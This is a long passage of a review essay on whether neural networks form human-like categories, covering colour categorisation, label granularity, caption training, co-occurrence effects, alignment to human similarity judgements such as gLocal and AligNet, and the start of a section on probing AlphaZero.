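Similarity between colours depends much more on the eye. Most people have three kinds of colour-sensitive cell, and two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths look the same to them if both affect those cells in the same way. An animal with a fourth kind might see the two lights as obviously different colours. Nearly everyone could therefore agree about which colours are similar even if that arrangement isn't natural for the data, since a capable learner with different sensors could arrive at a different one.

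The boundary between a *bouteille* and a *flacon* depends on local use, and can change even when the bottles and people's eyesight do not. Many categories have more than one source. In *Color Naming Reflects Both Perceptual Structure and Communicative Need*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues argue that colour names depend both on which colours look alike to people and on which colours people need to talk about.

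A network that groups birds and fish as people do may have learned the same structure in the world that people did. Matching people's colour categories usually requires some information about human vision as well, and studies of colour differ in where the network got it.

### Colour from words and from pixels

People write about colours in ways that reflect how the colours look, so a language model could learn which colours are similar without seeing any. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared distances in CIELAB with the similarity structure of 18 English colour words in models trained only on text. The highest rank correlation was 0.33. When the words were placed in standard sentences, the correlation rose from 0.08 in the smallest version of BERT to 0.24 in the largest. Simple counts of which words occur together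 gave a correlation of 0.17, which fits the argument that co-occurrence carries information about similarity.

These modest correlations came from broad groups of colours. BERT placed violet near purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive and black, as CIELAB does, but its ordering within such groups did not consistently match CIELAB's. Colours that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", tended to match less well. Abdou and colleagues point out that people blind from birth also know a good deal about which colours are similar, so people evidently learn some of this structure from language too.

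Huh and colleagues looked for the same structure in images, without using words. They sampled pixels from small photographs, counted how often colours occurred within four pixels of each other, and placed colours close together if they co-occurred more often than chance. After rotation and rescaling, the arrangement looked much like CIELAB, and so did arrangements from two language models. They compared the arrangements by eye and gave no score.

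The pixel result is better evidence for structure in the world than the text result, because it doesn't rely on people's descriptions of colours. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to one surface under gradually changing light, so similar colours should occur together in any photograph. But cameras record red, green and blue because those three are enough to reproduce colours for human eyes. A camera with different filters would merge a different set of colours, and co-occurrence could not separate them. An arrangement of colours also has no boundaries, so neither study shows that a network has colour categories.

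### Colour categories in an object-recognition network

de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, looked for boundaries directly. They took a network trained to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs and replaced its last layer, leaving the rest fixed. They trained the new layer to sort coloured words by hue, using examples from a few narrow bands, and then tested which band it assigned every other hue to. They repeated this many times with the bands in slightly different positions.

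Most of the borders between the network's answers stayed roughly in place when the bands moved, at about seven points on the hue circle. If the network represented hue as a smooth continuum, the borders should have moved with the bands. Ten people who matched each colour to one of seven discs had similar borders, with narrow categories between red and yellow and the broadest in the green region.

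The borders depended on the task. A network trained on the same photographs to tell natural scenes from man-made ones did not divide the hues in a human-like way. The distribution of colours in the photographs may explain part of the result, as de Vries and colleagues suggest, but it can't explain why the two networks differed. Recognising objects seems to make some colour distinctions more useful than others. That could be true for many learners, and there is evidence that infants respond to colour categories before they can speak. But people chose the objects that the network had to recognise, and one of the object-trained network's borders, between green and turquoise, falls within a range that most of the survey's languages cover with a single word. De Vries and colleagues propose training networks on images from different cultures to see whether the borders follow local colour categories.

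### Networks that invent colour words

In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues had two networks develop their own words for colours. The first network received a colour chip and sent the second a single symbol from a set of 1,024. The second then had to decide which of two chips the first had received. The training did not reward simplicity, and the networks had enough symbols to give every chip its own name.

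The resulting systems were about as efficient as human languages and had a similar range of complexity. They were simpler than success in the game required. In the hardest version, the best pair of networks chose correctly 95% of the time with a complexity of 2.5 bits, while the simplest perfect system that Chaabouni and colleagues could build by clustering the colours needed 5.4 bits. When the researchers let the networks send increasingly continuous signals instead of discrete symbols, the systems became more complex and eventually lost their efficiency. The researchers conclude that efficient colour naming comes from communicating in discrete symbols rather than from human biology.

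That seems right about the balance between simplicity and accuracy, but not about the categories themselves. The networks received the colours as CIELAB coordinates, so human colour similarity was part of their input, yet their categories still differed somewhat from human ones. The networks of Carlsson and colleagues also received CIELAB coordinates, and they earned more reward for guesses that looked closer to the right colour.

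### Human colour thresholds

Researchers can also test whether networks are sensitive to the same small colour differences as people. In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) tested more than 50 vision networks against the regions of colour space within which people can't tell a shade from a reference colour. For each reference colour, they sampled 250 shades inside the human region and 250 outside it, then took the 250 that the network represented as most similar to the reference. The score is the number of shades in both the network's set and the set from inside the human region, divided by the number in either.

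The best network scored about 0.22, and larger networks were not consistently better. Ehab and colleagues conclude that current training does not produce human-like colour thresholds. But if the method worked as they describe, choosing 250 shades at random would give an overlap of about 125 and a score of about 0.33. Every network scored lower than that, which is strange, especially since the similarity maps for several networks partly followed the shape of the human regions. We therefore can't use the score to judge how poor the match is.

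Other evidence points to an incomplete match. Ehab and colleagues describe a 2025 study that compared 16 networks with human similarity judgements of 93 colours. Only versions of CLIP, which learns from captions, matched people in fine detail. But a network does not have to match human discrimination thresholds to share human categories. Two greens that a person can only just tell apart are both green, so a network could miss the difference and still have the human category.

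## Experiments on labels, captions and training images as the source of human-like categories

The colour-naming networks received human colour similarity as part of their input, so their words unsurprisingly followed it in part. Networks that learn from photographs can also pick up human categories, in ways that are harder to notice. There are five main ways, and experiments could show how much each one matters.

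| Route | How human categories get in | Experiment that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels | ImageNet's labels come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy | Keep the photographs and the network, and change only the labels |
| Captions | Writers mention things they have words for | Train on the same photographs with and without captions |
| Photographs | People choose a subject, put it in the middle and keep the best pictures | Train on video from a camera that nobody aimed |
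| Image alterations | The designer decides which changes leave a picture's subject the same | Change only how training pairs are made |
| Test items | Researchers collect items by noun, so every item has a named category | Test on items that nobody selected by name |

Experiments that remove one source of human categories, such as labels, usually leave the others in place. Some datasets also build in human categories deliberately. *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning* introduces ecoset, a collection of more than 1.5 million photographs in 565 basic-level categories. Its makers chose categories whose names are common and refer to concrete things, to reflect which objects matter to people. If a network trained on ecoset groups objects as people do, this selection may be part of the reason.

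### Eight classes instead of a thousand

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, changed only the labels. They ran about 1.26 million ImageNet photographs through an existing network and found the principal components of its representation. Photographs above the median on the first component formed one class, and the rest formed the other. Splitting at the median of the second component as well gave four classes, adding the third gave eight, and so on up to 64. For example, photographs above the median on the first and third components but below it on the second formed one of the eight classes. The classes had no names, and each contained many different kinds of things. When the labels came from CLIP, the smallest of the eight classes had about 94,000 photographs and the largest about 221,000.

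Mehta and Bonner then trained new networks from random starting weights to predict the classes, so only the labels came from the old network. Most of the new networks were fairly small and modelled on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For comparison, they trained the same network in the same way on ImageNet's original 1,000 labels. They used RSA to compare all the networks with the THINGS odd-one-out judgements, fMRI recordings from eight people and electrode recordings from two macaques, without any adjustment to fit these data.

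The networks trained on eight classes matched human similarity judgements substantially better than those trained on 1,000. Two classes were enough to outperform 1,000 when the labels came from AlexNet or CLIP. The network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes did better than the 1,000-class network on 82% of the 1,854 THINGS objects. It also scored higher than every pretrained network in the comparison, including CLIP itself and DINOv3, although Mehta and Bonner did not test those differences for statistical significance. Eight classes were also enough to match or exceed the 1,000-class network's fit to late visual areas in people and monkeys. Three newer architectures gave similar results.

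Less detailed labels help because they group related things together. With 1,000 labels, the penalty for mistaking a spaniel for a terrier is as large as for mistaking it for a lorry, so the labels themselves don't train the network to put dogs near other dogs, but a label that most animals share does. Odd-one-out choices in THINGS depend heavily on how broad categories relate, so training on coarse labels rewards much of what the test measures. In Mehta and Bonner's plots, people and the eight-class network both separate animals, food and vehicles sharply, whereas the 1,000-class network spreads them more diffusely.

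The result is less informative about similarities within a category. Mehta and Bonner report that the eight-class network did better in all ten broad categories they examined, but their measure used each object's similarity to every other object, not just to those in its own category. A network could do better on animals simply because it separates them more from tools.

The coarse networks' advantage in brain areas also depended on using raw similarities. When Mehta and Bonner used regression, which can give more weight to any feature that helps, the coarse networks came close to the 1,000-class network at eight classes and matched it by 32, but did not clearly beat it. So the coarse labels seem to have changed how the network arranged its information more than how much information it had. Keeping only the largest components of the 1,000-class representation did not reproduce the effect.

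Some coarse divisions work much better than others. When Mehta and Bonner derived classes from raw pixels, which mostly reflect things like brightness and contrast, the resulting networks matched late visual areas less well than an untrained network did. Replacing each ImageNet category with a broader WordNet category matched human similarity judgments better than the original labels only with ten or more classes, and matched brain responses better only with 57. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* reports that further training that biased a network towards animals raised its correlation with the front part of the ventral temporal cortex to 0.18, compared with 0.11 for a bias towards objects and 0.08 for the ordinary ImageNet network.

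### What the labels inherit

The labels derived from CLIP may contain knowledge that CLIP got from captions. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures, and what it learned determines which photographs share a label. This is true even with only eight classes, where a label carries at most three bits of information per photograph, compared with about ten for 1,000 classes. Mehta and Bonner accept that the number of bits does not limit the knowledge used to divide the photographs into classes.

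In their experiment with little data, networks trained with coarse CLIP-derived labels on 10,000 photographs, ten from each ImageNet category, matched human similarity judgments better than the 1,000-class network trained on about a million. Human-like similarity may be easy to learn once a network is given the right coarse categories. But these categories came from CLIP, which had already learned from far more data, so the experiment does not show that a network could discover them from 10,000 photographs.

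The controls used other sources of labels, which had different amounts of human input.

| Source of the labels | Human input behind them | Result with eight classes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Captions | Beats 1,000 labels on human similarity |
| AlexNet | ImageNet's 1,000 labels | Beats 1,000 labels on human similarity |
| DINOv3 | The choice of photographs, but no labels or captions | Beats 1,000 labels on human similarity |
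| Handcrafted | People chose the classes | Beats 1,000 labels on human similarity, slightly below CLIP |
| Raw pixels | The choice of photographs | Matches late visual areas less well than no training |

The AlexNet result shows that captions aren't necessary, but human labels may still be, because AlexNet had already learned ImageNet's categories when Mehta and Bonner used it to create broader ones.

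The handcrafted classes combined three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A language model classified each ImageNet category on all three, and the researchers corrected its answers. The success of these classes shows that the effect doesn't depend on principal components or on a pretrained source network. It is no evidence that networks don't need human categories, because people chose the distinctions and had good reason to expect them to work. Neuroscientists already knew that all three help to organise the late visual areas.

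DINOv3 is the most useful control because it learned without labels or captions. Classes derived from it had a statistically significant advantage over ImageNet's 1,000 labels on human similarity when there were eight or more classes, but not when there were two or four. So without human labels or captions, human likeness on this test was at least as high as with ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

Other comparisons suggest that labels aren't essential. In *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (2022), Talia Konkle and George Alvarez found that self-supervised networks matched the brain's visual areas about as well as label-trained ones, although they were worse at categorising objects. Neither kind of network fully captured how later visual areas respond to inanimate objects.

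All of these results still depend on photographs that people chose. People gathered ImageNet's pictures to illustrate 1,000 nouns, and the principal components depend on which pictures are included. CLIP's first component on these pictures separates natural objects from artefacts, and its second separates big cats from fruit on branches. If the nouns had all been names of minerals, no component could have separated natural objects from artefacts.

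### Captions with the photographs held fixed

Huh and colleagues found that CLIP's representations are more similar to those of language models than other vision networks' are, but that further training on ImageNet labels reduces this similarity. Those labels are also English nouns, so CLIP must share more with language models than a set of object names. Captions can include information that a single label leaves out, such as that a dog is on a beach or that a crown belongs to a king. But CLIP was also trained on hundreds of times as many pictures as a network trained on ImageNet, so its greater similarity to language models might come from the pictures rather than the captions.

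*SLIP* (2021) combined two training methods, matching altered versions of the same picture and matching pictures with captions. It trained networks of the same design on the same 15 million photographs, using each method alone and both together, so researchers can compare networks trained with and without captions.

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2023) used these networks in *Controlled Assessment of CLIP-Style Language-Aligned Vision Models*. They found no evidence that captions improved predictions of activity in human visual areas, but strong evidence that captions improved predictions of how people rate images.

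In *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) used regression on 180 networks to predict people's average ratings of how arousing, pleasant or beautiful images were. The best vision-only network explained 73% of the variation that any model could explain, and the best version of CLIP explained 87%. Networks trained with captions still did better when the photographs and architecture were the same. Labels made no detectable difference. Among networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the average correlation with the ratings was 0.685 with labels and 0.688 without.

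Ratings of beauty are only indirect evidence about categories, though, because two people can agree that a photograph is beautiful and still disagree about which things belong in the same category as its subject. We therefore can't infer from the SLIP results how much human likeness would remain on the odd-one-out task without captions. Earlier, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that caption-trained networks did better on that task for some kinds of object, but those networks were also trained on different photographs.

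Studies of the brain disagree about the role of captions. In 2023, Aria Wang and colleagues found that CLIP predicted activity in late visual areas better than earlier models had. Their paper's title includes two possible causes, "natural language supervision with a large and diverse dataset". The SLIP comparison found no benefit from language supervision when the dataset was held fixed. *Saliency Suppressed, Semantics Surfaced* (2024) found that training with captions seems to help networks encode meaning and ignore merely eye-catching parts of a picture, but it also suggests that CLIP's advantage may come more from complex scenes than from language. *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also used evidence from people with brain damage, and concluded that language does influence human vision. This could be true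 even if a network can match visual areas without captions, because language might alter a person's vision without being the only way to produce such a structure.

Monkeys are a good test because they have no language. *Is visual cortex really "language-aligned"?* (Conwell, MacMahon and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000 captioned photographs that both people and macaques had viewed. Language models received only the captions. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured activity in late visual areas.

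| Kind of network | People | Macaques |
|---|---|---|
| Language only | 0.332 | 0.343 |
| Vision only | 0.365 | 0.441 |
| Vision trained with captions | 0.365 | 0.415 |

Language models predicted the macaque brain recordings as well as the human ones, so this kind of match can't show that language has shaped human vision. The researchers also used the macaque recordings to predict the human ones and examined what remained unexplained. If language accounted for what is special about human vision, language models should have predicted this remainder best, but their correlation with it was 0.095, compared with 0.187 for vision networks.

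Conwell, MacMahon and colleagues conclude that language reflects a structure in the visual world that people find intuitive long before they can speak. Some of the structure that people express in captions does seem to exist in macaques, which can't read. But macaques are closely related to people and have similar eyes, so they provide little independent evidence about what any learner would find. The study also used regression, so it doesn't show that brains and networks group things in the same way.

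### Forks, plates and random crops

When a self-supervised network learns from two altered versions of one photograph, people still choose the alterations. Cropping is common because two parts of a picture often show the same thing. In *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026) estimate that about 15% of pairs of crops from ImageNet show different kinds of object. One crop might show a mug and the other the food next to it. Training then unintentionally gives mugs and food similar representations.

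Huh and colleagues describe this co-occurrence in their mathematical argument, and Aubret and colleagues tested whether it appears in real networks. They removed the backgrounds from photographs of single objects, so that a network could associate forks with plates only if it had learned to do so in training. They then compared how similarly each layer represented two objects with how often those objects appeared together in three large collections of scenes.

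The match was usually strongest in the projection head, a few extra layers that engineers add for training and normally discard afterwards. In the self-supervised network DINO, for instance, the rank correlation with co-occurrence in one collection rose from 0.09 in the last ordinary layer to 0.33 in the projection head. (These figures are Kendall's tau, which usually gives lower values than Spearman's correlation.) Between the same layers, the network became worse at recognising that two pictures showed the same kind of object. It seems to group things first by kind, and then partly by where they occur.

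Human similarity judgements also follow co-occurrence to some extent. Aubret and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.37 between how often two kinds of object appear together and how often people pair them in the odd-one-out task. In all five networks they examined most closely, at least one layer of the projection head matched human judgements better than the last ordinary layer, though DINO improved only from 0.305 to 0.311. Across 101 layers from 26 networks, layers that encoded co-occurrence better tended to match human judgements better, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52 depending on the collection of scenes. Layers from the same network are not independent, so this is weaker evidence than 101 separate cases would be.

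To test for a causal effect, the researchers changed which pictures were paired. They randomly assigned ImageNet's categories to 300 artificial contexts, so boats might share a context with elephants, and sometimes trained the network to match pictures of two different categories from the same context. When they did this for 30% of pairs, ImageNet accuracy rose by up to 5.5 percentage points. At higher percentages, accuracy fell. Even arbitrary associations can help a network learn categories if they recur often enough. But the researchers used ImageNet's labels to form the contexts, and they measured accuracy rather than agreement with people. The experiment also doesn't show how much human likeness would remain if a network learned without crops.

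If co-occurrence does explain some of the match with people, that part isn't simply copied from labels, since any learner with the same kitchen photographs could find that forks go with plates. But this regularity in the data comes from human habits: forks and plates occur together because people lay tables with them.

### Video from a child's head

When a camera is worn on a child's head, no photographer composes the images or selects the good ones, and many are blurred or badly framed. Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained self-supervised networks on about 200 hours of such video, recorded from a single child over two years. Without labels, the networks learned some broad categories, and the best reached on average about 70% of the performance of a strong ImageNet-trained network. Two hundred hours is two or three weeks of a child's waking life, so a larger sample might narrow the gap.

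In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Wentao Wang, Orhan and Lake added language by training a network to match frames of one child's video with what adults were saying at the time, using about 61 hours of recordings. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This shows that a network needs little language to connect words with the things it has seen. Because the adults' words were part of the training, the experiment doesn't test whether categories form without language.

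These results suggest that a network can learn a good deal about human categories without carefully composed photographs. But the 70% figure measures how well researchers can use the network to sort pictures into human-defined categories, not how much of its agreement with human similarity judgements remains.

Human choices also shape the video. A child looks at faces, toys and food more than at the ceiling, and adults decide what is in the room. Aubret and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Timothy Schaumlöffel and others in which networks learned to keep their representations steady over time in video from people's point of view. This helped the networks represent the contexts in which objects occur, and people arrange most of those contexts in a home. Video from a camera attached to a fox would provide a better test of whether people's surroundings matter.

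### The same examples for children and a network

Learners given the same examples can still form different categories. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) taught invented categories such as "modi" to 24 children aged five to seven and to an 18-layer neural network. Size, shape or surface pattern defined each category. The learners received six pairs of pictures, with one, three or all six pairs labeled, and then had to identify members of the category among new pictures.

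In the easy version, members and non-members in a pair differed only in the defining feature, while in the hard version they also differed in other ways. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Defining feature | Children, easy, one labelled pair | Network, easy, one labelled pair | Children, hard, six labelled pairs | Network, hard, six labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 69% | 91% | 48% | 100% |
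| Shape | 100% | 53% | 90% | 60% |
| Pattern | 100% | 68% | 82% | 93% |

Children found shape easy and size difficult, while the network had the opposite pattern. Extra labels helped the network but made no reliable difference to the children. The conditions weren't quite equal, because for unlabelled pairs the network still received a signal showing whether the two pictures belonged to the same category, while the children only heard "Look at these!" The network had trouble with shape despite this advantage.

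The pictures contained the information for all three kinds of category, so the learner's preferences determined which were easy to learn. This counts against the idea that the data alone single out the categories people use. But the children's preference for shape may also have come from data. They had spent at least five years learning words, and many of the names for everyday objects apply to things of similar shape. Qiu and Leong cite earlier work by Reuben Feinman and Lake in which simple networks acquired a preference for shape from only three or four examples. A network with a child's experience might therefore have behaved more like a child.

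### Test items with English names

However a network was trained, researchers usually test its likeness to humans on items that people picked by name, as in THINGS. Mehta and Bonner used recordings from macaques instead of human judgments, but the macaques viewed photographs of THINGS objects, so people had still chosen the items. Aubret and colleagues could use only categories that appeared in both their scene collections and their pictures of single objects, which left 53 in one comparison.

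This selection can make agreement look too high. Suppose a network groups wet pavements with the backs of spoons because both reflect light similarly, but people see nothing in common between them. A test with one clear photograph of each named object might never include a wet pavement. A better test would take random frames from a camera that nobody aimed, cut out random patches ignoring object boundaries, and ask people which patch is the odd one out. People would probably agree with one another less than they do about whole objects, so researchers would need to measure a new noise ceiling. They could then compare a self-supervised network's scores on the patches and on THINGS, each relative to its own ceiling, to estimate how much of the network's human likeness comes from testing it on named objects.

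## Experiments that train networks on human similarity judgements

Removing labels or captions can show where a network's human-like categories came from. To test whether those categories help to predict anything, researchers adjust a trained network so that its similarity structure is closer to the human one, then check whether it gets better at other tasks. If human similarity were only a convention, adopting it should not help a network learn from a few examples or handle unfamiliar pictures. An improvement would suggest that human judgements contain information about the data that the network had not captured or had given too little weight. Such an improvement is harder to interpret, however, because people also wrote the answers to nearly all the tests.

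### Agreement with people and learning from few examples

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared existing networks without changing them. They first derived a prediction from information theory. Imagine a teacher who can see a new object and a student who can't. The teacher answers questions such as "is it more like a whale than a cow?", and the student uses the answers to place the object in its own space. If a share ε of such comparisons come out the other way in the student's space, each answer carries only this many bits of useful information:

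C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The number of questions the student needs is proportional to 1/C. A student who disagrees on 10% of comparisons needs about 1.9 times as many questions as one who agrees perfectly, and a student who disagrees on 30% needs about 8.4 times as many. At 50% the answers carry no information, but above 50% the task gets easier again because the student can reverse every answer. The theory therefore predicts that networks with very high or very low agreement will learn faster than those in between.

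Sucholutsky and Griffiths used more than 425,000 human similarity judgements to test this on 491 vision networks trained on ImageNet. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of unusual pictures.

| Pictures | Five most aligned networks | Five nearest the average | Five least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most ImageNet networks | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 62% | 39% | 51% |
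| Black-and-white sketches | 48% | 27% | 38% |

Learning new categories from a few examples followed the same pattern, and alignment predicted about 20% of the variation in learning from one example. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weakest for handwritten digits, which look least like the objects people had judged.

The theory probably doesn't explain why the least aligned networks did well. It predicts the worst learning at 50% agreement, the level expected from a similarity structure unrelated to the human one. A network would have to reverse human judgements systematically to benefit from low alignment, and few are likely to do that. The experiment instead measured distance from the average network. Certain families of network may account for the result, since all the BEiT networks had very low alignment but learned well from few examples. Whatever the reason,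 Sucholutsky and Griffiths show that a network can learn human categories quickly without sharing the human similarity structure.

### A linear correction and the detail it can destroy

The most aligned networks might learn well for a reason other than their alignment, such as better training. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues therefore changed the alignment of existing networks directly in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023). They replaced each representation x with Wx + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. In the simplest version, they chose W and b to make people's odd-one-out choices on THINGS as probable as possible while penalising large weights.

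This naive version damages other abilities because the human choices contain little information about fine distinctions. Suppose one number in a representation separates animals from tools and another separates sparrows from finches. The THINGS triplets contain random objects, so they hardly ever include two small birds, and the second number barely helps predict the choices. The penalty therefore shrinks that number's weight towards zero, and sparrows and finches end up in nearly the same place. In a version of CLIP, only 12% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs kept the same nearest neighbour after the naive transformation.

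The improved version, gLocal, minimises this quantity:

(1 − α) · global loss + α · local loss + λ‖W − cI‖²

The global loss measures how badly the transformed similarities predict the human choices. For the local loss, the researchers convert each ImageNet photograph's similarities to the other photographs into probabilities, which are highest for its closest neighbours, and penalise any change in them. The last term pulls W towards cI, a table that only rescales the representation, so the number that separates sparrows from finches keeps its weight unless changing it reduces the other losses. With gLocal, 76% of photographs kept their nearest neighbour.

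The table gives the results for the same version of CLIP. Anomaly detection means recognising that a picture doesn't belong with a set of normal examples, and guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on THINGS | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Learning categories from five examples each | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Anomaly detection | 90.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |

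The largest gains came when the normal examples in the test were of different kinds from those the network had been given. For instance, a network given bears, leopards and lions as normal examples might also have to accept tigers and wolves as normal. On one such test, the score rose from 74% to 87%.

Networks trained only on ImageNet did not benefit consistently. ResNet-50 improved on some broad categories but got worse at most other tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that the transformation works only if a network already represents the properties people use, since a linear transformation can only reweight and recombine what is there. They also fitted gLocal to false choices, replacing each person's choice with one of the other two objects at random. This made the CLIP networks slightly worse than they were without the transformation, so not just any rearrangement helps. But random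 choices have no coherent structure, so a coherent but non-human similarity structure might have helped as much.

### AligNet: ten million generated judgements

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, published in *Nature* in November 2025, describes AligNet, a method that retrains the whole network, whereas a linear transformation leaves it unchanged. Retraining directly on the THINGS choices, which cover only 1,854 images, had usually made networks worse at learning ImageNet categories from one example. AligNet therefore uses the human choices to generate many more judgements, in three steps.

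1. The researchers fitted a linear transformation to SigLIP, a large network trained on captioned pictures. They fitted it to estimates of how people's choices on each triplet would divide, so that it also reflected people's uncertainty. Agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a noise ceiling of about 67%. The transformed network became the teacher.
2. They used the teacher's representations to sort about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into clusters, and drew ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, they recorded the probability the teacher gave to each possible pairing. No person judged these triplets.
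3. They retrained other networks, the students, to reproduce those probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

To test the students, the researchers collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people on three kinds of triplet. The table gives the range of scores for seven students. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Photographs in the triplet | Before | After | Agreement among people |
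|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 35–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from one category | 41–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | 93–94% | 89% |

Some networks' scores exceed the rate at which people agree with one another because the researchers compared the networks with the majority choice, which is less erratic than one person's. Retraining helped most on triplets from three different categories. Before retraining, one network placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds, but afterwards it placed them near other animals. The students also became uncertain about the triplets that people took longer to judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025, answered the same questions directly and scored 61% on triplets from three different categories, below all the retrained students.

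Learning from a single example per category also improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset, and DINOv2's accuracy on breeds of cat and dog rose to 2.7 times its previous level. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points on the photographs that fool most ImageNet networks. All the students improved on all four of the BREEDS tests, in which a network might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles. Declines on other tests were mostly small. SigLIP students, for example, got slightly worse at recognising corrupted pictures and artistic renditions.

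### What the human choices added

To see how much the human judgements contributed, the researchers repeated the procedure with a teacher that had not been fitted to them. A standard network trained on ImageNet labels initially scored 35% for agreement with people on THINGS. It scored 47% after learning from the unfitted teacher and 60% after learning from the fitted one.

Human similarity judgements mattered much less for learning from one example. Most of that improvement also appeared with the unfitted teacher, so it came from the teacher's own training and the method of retraining. The fitted teacher did better in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset, a small but statistically significant advantage. Human similarity judgements therefore explain only part of AligNet's gain. Even the unfitted teacher was exposed to human categories, because SigLIP learned from captions. Its success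 fits the earlier finding that coarse labels can make a network more human-like without any similarity judgements.

The researchers also trained a network from random weights using only the generated judgements. It nearly matched the other students on THINGS and on two of the BREEDS tests, but reached only about 27% accuracy when learning ImageNet categories from one example each, compared with 56% for a SigLIP student of the same size. Human judgements of broad similarity evidently contain much of the information needed for BREEDS, but much less of what is needed to tell a thousand categories apart.

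### Similarity that changes with context

AligNet gives each network one fixed similarity structure, but people group things differently in different contexts. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* models this by letting a context image c change the weights in the similarity between images i and j:

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

Here A_c is a table of weights that a small network computes from the context image. One of the study's examples uses pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. In a simplified version, each picture has one number for containing an animal and one for containing a vehicle, so the dog is (1, 0), the canoe is (0, 1) and the cart is (1, 1). If the context gives animals weight a and vehicles weight v, the dog and cart have similarity a, the canoe and cart have similarity v, and the dog and canoe have similarity zero. The canoe is the odd one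 out if a is larger than v, and the dog is the odd one out if v is larger. When the context was a picture of a deer, people left out the canoe, while a model with fixed similarities left out the dog.

DINOv2 predicted human choices with 53.6% accuracy originally, 59.0% with a fixed linear transformation and 65.7% with context. For the AligNet version of DINOv2, the figures were 57.7%, 59.8% and 68.7%. Context was almost guaranteed to help somewhat because of how the researchers built the triplets. People had originally picked the two pictures most like a central picture. That central picture then became the context, so a model without it lacked information that people had used. The study measured only how well the models predicted human choices, so we don't know whether similarity that changes with context helps with anything else.

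Still, the cart belongs with the canoe for some purposes and with the dog for others. A fixed structure has to compromise between these groupings, and it will help most on tests of the groupings it weights most heavily.

### Gains on tests that people labelled

If people class whales as fish, a network trained on their similarity judgements will probably learn faster from photographs they have labelled. The gain would come from the labels and the judgements following the same classification, so it would not show that whales are fish.

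BREEDS is the test most open to this objection. Its broad categories come from WordNet, so a network scores better if it groups things as people do. The objection applies a little less to the photographs that fool most networks, because their difficulty lies in the picture rather than in how broadly people group things. But the correct answer is still a human category, so a gain there shows only that human-like structure helps a network recognise human categories in harder conditions. Sucholutsky and Griffiths accept a similar limit. They assumed tasks that people design or can easily solve, and say that for problems such as protein folding, a network should match the laws of the system rather than human representations.

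The objection applies least to species labels. The single-example tests for AligNet included types of bird and flower. People named the species and labelled the photographs, but which species a bird belongs to depends on its ancestry. The THINGS judgements were mostly about much broader differences, so if they help a network tell species apart, they contain information about a division that the judges did not supply. Breeds of cat and dog are a weaker case because breeders created many of them to suit human tastes. Even for species, the only relevant evidence is the fitted teacher's advantage over the unfitted one, which was small on average.

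DINO learned from ImageNet photographs without labels or captions, and a linear transformation fitted to human choices raised its agreement with people on THINGS from 47% to 57%. The transformation only reweights what DINO had learned from photographs, so human similarity judgements are related to how things look, even if they are a convention. But finding the right weights required human choices. A linear transformation could also group dogs with teapots if a network represents both, so recovering a grouping this way doesn't make it natural for the data.

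## Networks trained without human categories: chess, matter and planetary motion

In the experiments described so far, people had taken the photographs, written the labels or judged the similarities. Some networks learn from other material, such as chess games that a program plays against itself, calculated energies of crystals, or simulated orbits. Nobody sorts this material into categories, but each field has human concepts, such as king safety or gravitational force, that researchers can compare with what a network learns. If a network learns one of these concepts, the concept can't have come from a label.

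### Human concepts in a self-taught chess program

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess without any human games. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A search program uses these outputs to explore continuations. Training adjusts the network so that its outputs match the moves the search ranks highest and the results of the games.

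In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), researchers looked for human concepts in this network by probing. A probe is a simple formula that predicts the value of a concept from the numbers in one layer. If z is the list of numbers that the layer computes for a position, the prediction is

w · z + b

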